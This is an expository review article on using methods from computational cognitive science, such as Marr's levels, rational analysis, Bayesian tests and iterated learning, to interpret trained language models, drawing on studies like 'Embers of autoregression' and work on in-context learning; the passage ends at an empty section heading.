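# Using computational cognitive science to interpret AI systems that were not designed to match human cognition

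## Why trained AI systems are hard to interpret and what cognitive science offers

Computational cognitive science studies the mind as a system that processes information, using theories precise enough to write as equations or run as programs. Because researchers cannot observe thought directly, they infer how people perceive, remember and decide from their answers, mistakes and response times, and from partial measurements of the brain. Since the late 2010s, some of these researchers, together with computer scientists, have applied the same methods to artificial intelligence, mainly to large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) and models that classify or describe images. Even the engineers who build these systems cannot tell how they arrive at an answer just by examining the finished system.

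### How training produces a procedure that nobody wrote

An artificial neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The input is a list of numbers. Each layer of simple units multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, sums the results and passes them on, and the last layer produces the output. Engineers choose the architecture (how the layers are arranged), the training data and the training objective (the quantity that training has to improve), but not the weights, which start out as random numbers.

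A language model is first trained to predict text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If *p* was 0.5, the penalty is 0.69; if it was 0.01, the penalty is 4.6. The program uses calculus to find which direction of change in each weight would reduce the penalty, and moves every weight a small step in that direction. It repeats this process with more text an enormous number of times.

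Nothing in this loop specifies grammar, arithmetic or facts about the world. Training will tend towards weights that track whether a subject is singular if they lower the penalty, but it may settle on weights that memorise common phrases if those lower it just as well. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), in *Machine behaviour*, observe that the code for building and training a model can be simple while the result is so complex that its own makers struggle to interpret it. With language models, researchers also have to discover what the models can do. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Psychology*, note that engineers of earlier systems knew what task a system had learned but not how it did it, whereas language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt even though nobody explicitly trained them to.

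Having a trained network's weights is not enough to understand it. Taylor and Taylor (2020), in *Artificial cognition*, estimate that fifty years would be too short to read every parameter of some image classifiers. The science writer Anil Ananthaswamy, in *Using Tools of Cognitive Science to Decipher Modern Artificial Intelligence*, puts the largest language models at more than half a trillion parameters, which would take nearly 16,000 years to read at one per second. Reading them all would not help much either, since a single weight rarely means anything apart from the others. Taylor and Taylor quote a 2019 remark by Lillicrap and Kording that one can have a complete description of a trained network, including every weight and operation, and still not understand how its processing works.

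A language model trained only to predict text, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives. It may answer a question with three more questions, because questions often come in lists. Most people never use a base model directly, because developers train it further as an assistant or a reasoner, producing a post-trained model. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes the usual method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1: training on selected examples of step-by-step reasoning, then reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward. Reasoning models earn rewards for answers that a program can check, while rewards for assistants often come from human ratings. Post-training makes it harder to draw conclusions from a model's behaviour. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and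 colleagues, 2025) compares a model trained on human ratings to a participant in a psychology study who gives the answer that the experimenter seems to want. For example, a cautious reply on a sensitive subject may reflect post-training and reveal little about the associations the model learned from predicting text.

Secrecy also makes AI systems hard to interpret. The companies behind many leading models publish neither the weights nor the training data, so outsiders can only send in text and read the output. A company that sells access to a post-trained model may also withhold the base model, which leaves outsiders unable to tell which stage of training produced a given behavior. Even if a company released the weights, the model's complexity would still make it hard to interpret.

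### Psychologists' methods come to AI

Psychologists have long worked under both handicaps. In 1868 Franciscus Donders measured the duration of a mental step he could not observe. He timed people responding to a signal, timed them again on a task that also required a choice, and took the difference as the time needed to choose. Tom Griffiths, who directs Princeton's AI Lab, told Ananthaswamy that AI researchers now face the problem cognitive scientists have faced for seventy years, that of making sense of a complex system from its behaviour.

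According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the founders of cognitive science thought behaviourism was insufficient because it dealt only with stimuli and responses. They also thought neuroscience was premature while nobody knew which algorithms the neurons carried out. Both objections apply quite well to AI research, since test scores record only how a system responds to inputs, and its weights are hard to interpret without knowing which algorithms they implement.

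Rahwan and colleagues modelled their research programme on ethology, the study of animal behaviour. Nikolaas Tinbergen, one of the founders of ethology, asked four questions about any behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how the individual acquires it, what function it serves and how it evolved. For a driverless car that changes lanes, the first question concerns the driving policy and sensors, the second the training data and software updates, the third the buyers who prefer a car that protects its passengers, and the fourth the code that developers copied from earlier cars. The programme ranged from trading algorithms to dating sites and news feeds, and much of it concerned the effects of machines on society.

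Taylor and Taylor had the narrower aim of inferring the process inside a system from controlled experiments on it. They took the name "artificial cognition" from a 2017 study of whether image classifiers share children's preference for naming objects by shape. They mainly objected to the habit in machine learning of treating a higher score as proof that the builder understands the system, because a system can score higher for reasons unrelated to its inventor's latest idea. A psychology experiment tests rival explanations that predict different behaviour, so its result can rule out at least one of them.

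In the August 2024 version of their review, Hagendorff and colleagues applied the approach to language models under the name "machine psychology". Because these models can read instructions, many experiments on people are easy to transfer to them. The method also works on closed models and does not become harder as models grow. Each experiment uses a situation in which a system with a certain representation or ability should behave differently from one without it. The conclusion depends on a control condition that rules out other routes to the same behaviour.

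Governments have taken some interest too. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, proposes a half-day workshop for the Cognitive Science Society's July 2026 meeting in Rio de Janeiro. Two of the five organisers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Alignment here means getting AI systems to act consistently with human values even when nobody is monitoring them. According to the proposal, cognitive science has so far had too limited a role in how companies develop frontier systems. Most of the agenda concerns people: what human values are, what ratings from human judges measure, how weaker supervisors can oversee stronger systems, and how talking to AI changes what people value. One planned talk, Marcel Binz's "Post-training makes language models less human-like", bears directly on interpretation.

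### Marr's three levels

Much of this work uses the vocabulary of David Marr, a neuroscientist who set out three levels of analysis in his book *Vision* (1982). He introduced them with the example of a supermarket cash register.

The computational level concerns what a cash register computes and why that is the right thing to compute. Marr begins with what shoppers expect. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and adding nothing to a basket should not change the price. The total should be the same whatever the order of the goods, and whether the shopper pays for them together or in two piles. Returning an item should cancel its price. Marr concludes that only addition meets all these expectations, and this can be worked out without knowing what is inside the machine.

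The algorithmic level concerns how a system represents information and what steps it follows to process it. The number thirty-seven can be written as 37, as 100101 in binary, or as XXXVII in Roman numerals. Each notation makes some facts easier to see than others. For example, powers of ten are easier to recognize in decimal than in binary. The notation also affects which procedures are practical. With decimal numerals, a cash register can add the rightmost digits first and carry, but this method would not work with Roman numerals.

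The implementation level concerns which physical parts carry out the computation. A child adding numbers with a pencil may follow the same steps as a cash register built from transistors. Marr calls the levels only loosely coupled, meaning that an answer at one level leaves many possible answers at the others.

Marr gave the computational level priority. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, when the shape of a feather makes sense only once one understands aerodynamics. But he also thought that behaviour could distinguish between algorithms, because different algorithms fail in different ways when pushed to their limits. In 1976, for example, he and Tomaso Poggio proposed an algorithm for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes to recover depth. Experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain does not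 use it, and in 1979 they replaced it with another without changing their account of the problem.

Suppose someone asks a language model to add 36 and 59. At the computational level, the problem it solves could be finding the sum, which is what the user wants, or predicting what text would follow the question, which was its original training objective. Post-training may also have added a reward for correct answers. At the algorithmic level, the model might retrieve a memorised answer, carry digits as a child does, or use a method unlike any taught in school. The implementation level concerns which units and weighted connections perform those steps. A correct answer of 95 is compatible with all of these possibilities.

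### A family of methods for each level

Ku and colleagues use Marr's levels of analysis to sort the tools of cognitive science by the question each can help answer about a language model.

| Level | Question | Methods used on people | Counterparts for language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve, and what would an ideal solution be? | Rational analysis, which predicts behaviour from the best solution to the problem that shaped the system; tests against the rules of probability and decision theory | Predictions from the training objective; checks of whether the model's probability judgements fit together |
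| Algorithmic | By what representations and steps? | Reaction times, patterns of error, similarity judgements, word associations | Patterns of error, similarity judgements, word associations |
| Implementation | In what physical parts? | Brain recordings; switching neurons on and off with light | Measuring activations, the numbers computed inside the network; replacing some of them to see whether behaviour changes |

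In two rows of the table, AI systems are easier to study than people. There is no written record of what evolution optimised the brain to do, but engineers wrote down the training objective, and Ku and colleagues recommend starting there because it is the part people understand best. When the weights are public, researchers can also record every activation and alter any of them exactly, which no neuroscientist can do with a living brain. The middle row is the hard one. When a model is closed, its behaviour is the only evidence, and psychologists' experience is most useful. The paper surveys methods and illustrates them largely with Ku and colleagues' own studies, so how far each method can be trusted depends on the individual studies behind it.

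Budding and Zednik (2024), in *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, divide existing explanations of AI into "top-down" ones, which work from behaviour as psychology does, and "bottom-up" ones, which work from the parts as neuroscience does. Neither kind is enough on its own. A top-down account might correctly predict that a classifier will label a picture "cat" whenever it contains pointy ears, but this does not guarantee that anything in the network represents pointy ears, so an engineer who wants to change the behaviour does not know what to change. A bottom-up account might locate a unit that responds to pointy ears without showing that the unit contributes to the label "cat" or how the whole system will behave on a new picture. Budding and Zednik want cognitive models, by which they mean formal accounts of the process that must fit both the behaviour and the internal causes.

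An obvious objection to using Marr's levels is that a neural network does not come divided into three levels. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, finds the levels useful but calls them a "leaky abstraction", because where one ends and the next begins is usually a choice that has to be defended. The boundary between algorithm and implementation is clearer on an ordinary computer, where the same program can run on many chips. In a neural network, the weights are the closest thing to a program, and changing them changes the steps. Ku and colleagues place artificial neurons at the implementation level, but someone else could reserve that level for the processors in the data centre and count the neurons as part of the algorithm.

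Ku and colleagues concede most of this. They write that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, so some explanations of AI systems may span both levels. They add that the line between the computational and algorithmic levels is also blurred, since some cognitive scientists now ask which *procedure* would be best for a system with limited time and memory, a question that belongs to both. Others go further and doubt that many aspects of human behaviour have a functional explanation at all. The concession weakens the framework only slightly if the levels are treated as kinds of question, but seriously if they are treated as parts of the machine to be discovered. Either way, a result at one level needs extra evidence before it supports a claim at another.

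### Competence and performance

Behaviour can also mislead because a system's performance, what it does on a given occasion, may not reflect its competence, what it is able to do in principle. Linguists and psychologists use this distinction, which Noam Chomsky drew for language in 1965. For example, a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, urges researchers to apply the distinction between performance and competence to machines, as they already do with infants and apes. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing of gravity. Yet they stare longer when a puppet show presents an object floating without support, which suggests that they expected it to fall and merely lack control of their hands. The distinction can also help confirm that an ability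 is missing. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Because signing does not require speech, it became much safer to conclude that he lacked the ability.

The format of a test can hide what a language model is able to do. Millière and Rathkopf cite Hu and Frank, who tested models' grammar in two ways. They asked models which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", with 1 or 2 as the answer. They also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences, without asking a question. The models often did better on the direct comparison, so asking for a verdict had hidden some of their grasp of grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about false-belief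 tests, which check whether someone understands that another person can be mistaken. A base model may be unable to answer in the required format but still show this understanding in its probabilities.

Testing people and models under different conditions can also make the models look less capable than they are. In one comparison, people outperformed language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none of these. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt to make up for this, the models did as well as the people or better.

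This kind of excuse is dangerous because it is always available. Millière and Rathkopf accept it only if the supposed obstacle demonstrably lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. People disagree over the second condition. Webb and colleagues reported that language models match people at letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell scrambled the order of the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models of that time did badly without a tool. Whether counting is an outside obstacle or part of the skill depends on what one means by analogy, so more scores on the same puzzle will not settle the question.

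Success is equally open to doubt. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and so does a program that looks up memorised sums.

### Human-like behaviour, human-like structure and two strategies

A system has human-like behaviour if it gives the responses that people give, and human-like structure if it reaches them through similar representations and steps. Firestone points out that a system can have either without the other. A person and a machine may give the same responses for different reasons, or different responses despite similar abilities because they work under different constraints. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) reports that critics of language models as theories of the human mind make the first of these points in Marr's terms. They argue that a match with human behaviour at the computational level does not by itself justify conclusions about the algorithm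 or the implementation.

A system can also be competent without having a human-like structure. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a solution unlike ours can't be genuine. A network with a general method of addition can add, even if its method is strange to us. But the method matters a great deal for interpreting the network. If the network follows the same steps as people, a century of findings about human cognition can suggest where it will make mistakes. Those findings may not predict its answers to unfamiliar questions if it has only matched human answers on the questions tried so far.

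Researchers have responded with two strategies. The first is to reverse-engineer a finished system, working out from its behaviour and internals how it operates. The framework of Ku and colleagues falls entirely under this strategy, which does not require assuming that the system resembles a person. The second is to build systems with human-like structure from the start, in the hope that they will be easier to understand. *From Human Cognition to AI Reasoning*, a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2026, offers a reason of this sort by listing interpretability among the strengths of human intelligence that current systems often lack.

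The premise that human-like structure makes a machine easier to interpret needs an argument, because the human mind is itself hard to interpret. Psychologists have run experiments on it for a century and a half and still understand it only in part. Human-like structure would help only if their findings about people also apply to the machine, or if the design exposes steps that a reader can follow without those findings.

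## Predictions from the training objective and from ideal reasoning

Researchers can start to reverse-engineer a language model by working out how a good solution to its training objective would behave and then checking whether the model behaves that way.

### Rational analysis

The psychologist John Anderson developed this approach, called rational analysis, in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990). He described the problem that shaped a system in terms of the system's goal, environment, and computational limits. A researcher specifies all three, derives the behaviour that would best serve the goal, and compares it with what the system does. A mismatch means either that the researcher misdescribed the problem or that the system falls short of the ideal.

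*Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applies Anderson's scheme to language models. The goal is to predict the next word, the environment is text from the internet, and the limits are those of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. Many tests of these models are exams or psychology experiments written for people, and McCoy and colleagues wanted to find weaknesses that such tests would miss.

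They expected to find them where people use a model for something other than predicting text. They compare this to back pain. The mammalian body plan evolved for walking on four legs, so walking on two strains the human spine in ways that make no sense if one considers only upright walking. Similarly, a language model that counts words or decodes a cipher is doing a different task from the one it was trained on.

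### Deriving the embers of autoregression

Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it. Suppose a user gives a model a list and asks how many words it contains. Bayes' rule splits the probability of each possible answer into two factors:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each product by the sum of the products for all candidate answers gives the probabilities. The first factor, the likelihood, measures how well the input fits a given answer. The second, the prior, is how probable the answer is before seeing the input. For a language model, the prior depends on how common text like the answer is.

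When a question has only one right answer, the likelihood alone should determine the answer. If the task is to count a list of 29 words, every answer except 29 has a likelihood of zero, so its posterior probability is zero whatever its prior. But a neural network's estimates are rarely exact, and if some wrong answers keep a small likelihood, the prior also affects the result.

Suppose the right count is 29, and a network gives it a likelihood of 0.9 and gives 30 a likelihood of 0.05. Suppose also that "30" is twenty times as common in text as "29".

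| | Product for 29 | Product for 30 | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of 29 words | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.05 × 20 = 1 | 0.9 ÷ 1.9 = 47% |
| List of 30 words | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | 18 ÷ 18.05 = 99.7% |

The network counts both lists equally well, but a model that always gives its most probable answer would answer "30" for both. If "30" were less than eighteen times as common as "29", the model would get both right.

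McCoy and colleagues made two more predictions from the same reasoning. Models should do worse on tasks that are rare in the training data, because the data contain too few examples to estimate the likelihood well. Models should also sometimes do worse on improbable inputs, but less often, since neural networks can usually handle new inputs that resemble old ones.

All three predictions assume that the likelihood is imperfect. A flawless predictor of text would count to 29 as reliably as to 30, so the effect does not follow from the training objective alone. It also depends on Anderson's limits on computation, which here means assuming only that the network makes some errors.

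### What the tests found

McCoy and colleagues tested models from 2023 and early 2024. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 and 17% of the time when there were 29. GPT-4 also decoded messages in a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. It got 51% right when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. On a task that involved swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, its accuracy fell from 83% to 2%.

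Task frequency had an equally large effect. A shift of 13 places is common online because people use it to hide spoilers, while a shift of 12 is rare but no harder. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, and less than 3% on every other shift. Three of the five models could convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, which means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, but did poorly when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. All five sorted words better into alphabetical order than into reverse order, which the researchers estimate is 150 times rarer in internet text.

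As predicted, the probability of the input made little difference on most tasks. The exception was giving the birthdays of public figures, which a model can't work out and must have learned from training data that included that person.

GPT-4's errors also fit the derivation. When the right answer was a sentence about names being "chanted" for security reasons, GPT-4 wrote "changed". On one message with a shift of 10, it produced Hamlet's "To be or not to be". If a model can extract almost no information from a message, the likelihood is nearly flat and the answer depends mostly on the prior, which favours famous quotations.

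These comparisons are more convincing than a low test score because each pair of tasks requires nearly the same steps. McCoy and colleagues also controlled statistically for the length of the input and output. But they concede that any system that models the statistics of text would probably favour probable answers, so the results do not show that next-word prediction in particular is the cause. They did not test people on the same tasks, and people also read probable sentences more easily, so the effect alone does not show that models differ from humans.

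### Reasoning models and later tests

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues repeated some of their tests on OpenAI's reasoning model o1. It did much better than the earlier models on many of them, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

On the original datasets, o1 did about equally well on common and rare tasks. This could mean that task frequency no longer mattered, or that the tasks were too easy to show its effect, so the researchers made them harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1 was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. With improbable messages, it again did better on a shift of 13 than on a shift of 12.

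The number of tokens that o1 used before answering also measured difficulty, much as response times do for people. o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more tokens on the second task. Only two of the five pairs of tasks showed such a gap, but training can still affect how many tokens a model uses when its effect on accuracy is no longer visible.

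Nobody appears to have published the same tests on a leading model from 2025 or 2026. A model that can run code can decode any shift cipher with a few lines of Python, so the old scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. McCoy and colleagues had noticed that a version of GPT-4 that could run code did much better. They took this result as support for their approach, since Python should be good at such tasks and a text predictor should be bad at them.

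Some narrower experiments have since found related effects. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, handled a shift of 12 better on natural text than on random text. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used a copying task in which a sequence of tokens starts to repeat and the model has to continue it. Which tokens appear should make no difference, but all five small Pythia models did worse with rare tokens.

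Counts of how often a task appears online can't prove that frequency causes the difference, because rare tasks may differ from common ones in other ways. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) avoids this problem by inserting examples of two simple tasks, comparison and modular addition, into the training data at chosen frequencies. Of the models trained, which had between 4 million and 4 billion parameters, only the larger ones learned the rare tasks. Frequency therefore matters, but less as models grow, which fits the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on the earlier tests.

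The same reasoning applies to a model that counts things in a picture. The picture supplies the likelihood, and general knowledge supplies the prior. For example, *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes a test with 91 animals given an extra leg, such as five-legged dogs and three-legged birds. According to the review of earlier studies in *CounterCount* (2026), vision-language models can give the usual answer even when the image shows something else.

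### How the training data produce in-context learning

Anderson's scheme also covers the environment, which for a language model is its training data. The data help explain in-context learning, which is the ability of language models to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights.

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, suspected that in-context learning arises from the statistics of language. Words come in bursts, so an unusual surname may be absent from a thousand books and then appear on every page of the next. A few words are very common, while a huge number are rare.

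To vary these properties one at a time, the researchers trained transformers on images of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence showed eight characters with their labels and then a ninth that the network had to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could store the label in its weights. If the ninth character had already appeared in the sequence, the network could also copy its label from there.

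Two tests showed which strategy a network had learned. One used two characters that the network had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so the network had to look back at earlier examples to label them. The other used a familiar character with no earlier example of it, so the network had to rely on stored knowledge.

As characters appeared in bursts more often, the networks became better at looking back and worse at using stored labels. Increasing the number of different characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect. This is consistent with rational analysis, because storing a label is useful if the item will keep coming back, but looking back is better for an item that appears three times in one passage and then hardly ever again.

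Large language models can do both, but none of these networks could. Chan and colleagues then made each character's frequency proportional to 1/*r*^*s*, where *r* is the character's frequency rank and a higher *s* makes the frequencies more unequal. At *s* = 0, all characters were equally common and the networks only looked back. As *s* rose, they stored the labels of common characters but got worse at looking back. At *s* = 1, they did both well. Natural languages also have an *s* of about 1, though the researchers warn that the best value may depend on the training set-up.

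Architecture also mattered. When trained on the same data with the same number of parameters, recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time, never learned to look back. A prediction based only on the objective and the data would have been wrong about them.

In-context learning can also fade as training continues. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) followed networks for longer on a task they could solve either by in-context learning or by using information stored in their weights. In-context learning emerged first, then gave way to a mixture of the two strategies. A prediction based on the best solution therefore has to specify the point in training at which it applies.

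### When models memorise and when they generalise

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) expressed this as an equation in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They asked why a network would ever learn a general method when memorising its training tasks nearly always gives a lower penalty on the training data.

In one of their experiments, the researchers trained a transformer to predict the next ball in a sequence drawn from one of *D* urns. They compared it with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor works out which of the *D* training urns the balls probably came from. The generalising predictor allows for any mixture of colours and predicts from the counts so far.

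Suppose there were only two training urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, and a new sequence has six red balls and four blue. This sequence is 16 times as likely to come from the first urn as from the second, so the memorising predictor puts the chance of red at about 76%. The generalising predictor adds one to each count and gets 7/12, or about 58%. The memorising predictor's answer is better if the balls came from a training urn, while the generalising predictor's is better if they came from an urn with, say, 60% red.

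In the researchers' account, training gradually shifts the balance between the two predictors. After *N* steps of training, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

η = γ*N*^(1−α) × Δ*L* − *C*

Here Δ*L* is how much lower the memorising predictor's average penalty is, and *C* is how much its greater complexity counts against it. The researchers estimated each predictor's complexity by the compressed size of the code and data it needs. The constant γ sets how fast evidence builds up, the exponent 1−α gradually slows the buildup, and the constant β sets how steeply *C* rises with complexity. The network's prediction should then be a weighted average of the two ideal predictions, with a weight of 1/(1 + e^−η) on memorising.

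Early in training, *N* is small, the penalty for complexity dominates, and the network generalises. Later, the evidence outweighs the penalty and the network memorises. More urns make memorising more complex, so the network switches later. The equation predicts that the delay grows faster than the number of urns, and the experimental results matched this over most of the range tested.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only α, β and γ, without looking at the weights, and used them to predict the networks' outputs under training conditions left out of the fit. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.97 for the urns. For a task of fitting straight-line relationships, the average R² was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit. These predictions are very good, but the networks were small and the researchers already knew that two strategies explained nearly all of their behaviour.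 They also tested the equation only on sequences from the training tasks. Predicting text from the internet takes far more than two strategies, and nobody can list all the sources that generate it, as the researchers could with the urns.

### The dispute over whether in-context learning is Bayesian

Both ideal predictors in the urn experiment are Bayesian, as they start from a prior and update it with each ball. Several researchers had proposed that in-context learning in general approximates Bayesian inference. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this with a requirement called the martingale property:

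P(*Z*ₙ₊₁ = *z* | *Z*₁, …, *Z*ₙ) = P(*Z*ₙ₊ₖ = *z* | *Z*₁, …, *Z*ₙ)

If the order of the data carries no information, a prediction for the next observation should equal the prediction for any later one. So data that a model generates itself should not, on average, change its predictions. The generalising predictor passes this test. After six red balls and four blue, it gives red a probability of 7/12. If it then samples another draw from its own predictions, the draw is red with probability 7/12, which raises its next prediction for red to 8/13, or blue with probability 5/12, which lowers it to 7/13. The average is 7/12 × 8/13 + 5/12 × 7/13 = 7/12, the same as before.

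Failing the test could matter in practice. Falck and colleagues imagine a drug company that uses a language model to generate the second half of a clinical trial's data from the first half. If the model breaks the martingale property, its forecast may depend on the order in which it generates the missing patients' data, even though the order of patients in a trial carries no information.

In one experiment, the researchers gave 50 simulated coin flips to models such as GPT-3, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, and had them generate more. Over the next 25 flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Deviations were more frequent over 100 flips. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on made-up patient records written in words. The researchers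 concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis.

They recognised that a model could fail over a long run for trivial reasons. If it has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, the chance that it does so at least once is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. So they relied mainly on short runs and looked for deviations too large for ordinary approximation error to explain.

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) reply that sensitivity to order is a matter of degree. They measure it by how much it increases the prediction penalty, the quantity that training reduces. By this measure, transformers' predictions were closer to the Bayesian answer than to that of a simple alternative that uses the observed frequencies as its predictions. The researchers traced the sensitivity to positional encoding, the part of a transformer that represents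 each token's position in the sequence.

The two sides partly answer different questions. Falck and colleagues show that a language model's predictions for a list of coin flips differ from those of an ideal statistician who knows that order is irrelevant. But language models learn from text, where order nearly always matters, and a Bayesian who suspected a pattern in the flips would also break the martingale property. So the test rules out the Bayesian model that suits the clinical trial, but not others. Wurgaft and colleagues, whose networks were trained only on sequences of one kind, think the useful question is under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) similarly concludes that transformers can learn to predict as Bayesians do, but that this depends on their training.

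The weakness of this defence is that researchers who may choose the assumptions after seeing the behaviour can describe almost anything as optimal. Biologists have long made the same objection to explaining every animal trait as an adaptation. A rational analysis can answer the objection by predicting something new. The equation of Wurgaft and colleagues did so within its narrow range, but the claim that large language models are Bayesian under some assumptions predicts very little until someone states the assumptions.

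### The rules of probability as a yardstick

Ideal reasoning can also be useful as a standard when nobody expects the system to meet it. The rules of probability require that

P(A) + P(not A) − 1 = 0

If a model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% and the chance of no rain at 40%, the two add up to 110% instead of 100%, so at least one judgement must be wrong. We can tell this without knowing the true chance of rain. Similarly, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) should be zero for any two events A and B.

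Jian-Qiao Zhu and Tom Griffiths asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of logically related events and combined its answers in this way. Ku and colleagues report that the sums deviated systematically from zero, in patterns like those an earlier study found in people. When Zhu and Griffiths asked about the same event repeatedly, the answers varied most for events of intermediate probability and least for those near 0 or 1, as people's answers do.

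The systematic deviations are more informative than the pattern of variation. Random noise would push the sums above zero about as often as below, so it would not explain a consistent bias. But any noisy judgements that have to stay between 0 and 1 have less room to vary near the ends of the scale, so the similar pattern of variation is weak evidence that GPT-4 and people produce their judgements in the same way.

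Decision theory is another standard. Ku and colleagues report that, when offered gambles, models that wrote out their reasoning nearly always chose the one with the highest expected value. Without written reasoning, their choices were noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities. A single judgment of whether a model is rational would hide this difference.

Developers can also train models for better probability judgements. The StartLux-Decision models were trained with reinforcement learning to make well-calibrated decisions, and *StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports that the larger models gave more consistent probabilities across related questions. When the researchers removed a piece of supporting evidence, the probability of the supported answer fell in 90–97% of cases. Irrelevant changes moved it by less than 0.015 on average. Language models therefore need not be as incoherent as GPT-4,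 but improvement in one family with specialised training does not show that general-purpose assistants have improved too.

### Recovering a model's prior assumptions

If a model combines evidence with a prior, researchers should also be able to use Bayes' rule to infer the prior from the model's answers. For example, someone might tell a model how long a film has been running and ask for its total length. The answer would depend on what the model has learned about the length of films. Griffiths and colleagues used a simple Bayesian model of such predictions to estimate GPT-4's priors about how long things last or how large they become.

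Iterated learning recovers a prior without the researcher having to guess its shape. Psychologists first used it on people. Suppose an experimenter shows a model ten coin flips and asks it to estimate the coin's chance of heads. A program then simulates ten flips of a coin with that chance and shows them to the model in a new conversation, where the model gives a new estimate. After many rounds, the original flips no longer influence the estimates, which instead reflect the model's own expectations about coins.

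Suppose the estimate *h* comes from the prior P(*h*), the program draws data *d* from P(*d* | *h*), and the model draws a new estimate *h*′ from its posterior P(*h*′ | *d*). Then *h*′ and *d* have the same joint distribution as *h* and *d*, so *h*′ also follows the prior. Once the estimates follow the prior, they continue to do so, and under mild conditions the chain converges to the prior from any starting point.

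Ku and colleagues describe how Zhu and Griffiths used this procedure to explore language models' priors about causal relationships, probability distributions, and speculative events such as the development of superhuman AI. The results for speculative events describe the models' priors and are not forecasts.

The proof requires the model to sample its answers from a Bayesian posterior. A model that always gives its most probable answer does not sample, and the results of Falck and colleagues suggest that other models may not sample accurately either. The chain may still converge, but not necessarily to the prior. A careful study would therefore first test the procedure on a system with a known prior, or check that the recovered prior predicts the model's answers to new questions.

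### From why to how

A rational analysis can explain why a behaviour arises without showing how the network computes it. For example, when GPT-4 decoded a shift cipher, it wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". The network may have decoded a few letters and guessed a likely sentence from them, or it may have shifted every letter, made a mistake, and then chosen a word that fitted the context. Both procedures favour probable text, so the error does not show which one the network used.

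Models with the same main objective may well use different procedures. Claude 3 decoded some of the rare shifts that GPT-4 could not. This suggested to McCoy and colleagues that Claude 3's method was more general, though it also did best on a shift of 13. Similarly, Wurgaft and colleagues' equation treats a network as a mixture of two predictors, but a close match to the network's outputs does not establish that the network contains two separate parts.

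An ideal solution can still suggest what to look for inside a network. To predict the next flip of a coin, you only need to know how many flips there have been and how many came up heads. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* argues that a network trained to predict sequences should represent these summaries, and reports recovering the expected quantities from the networks' internal representations. This result narrows down the possible algorithms but doesn't show which one the network uses.

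### Post-training and the objective

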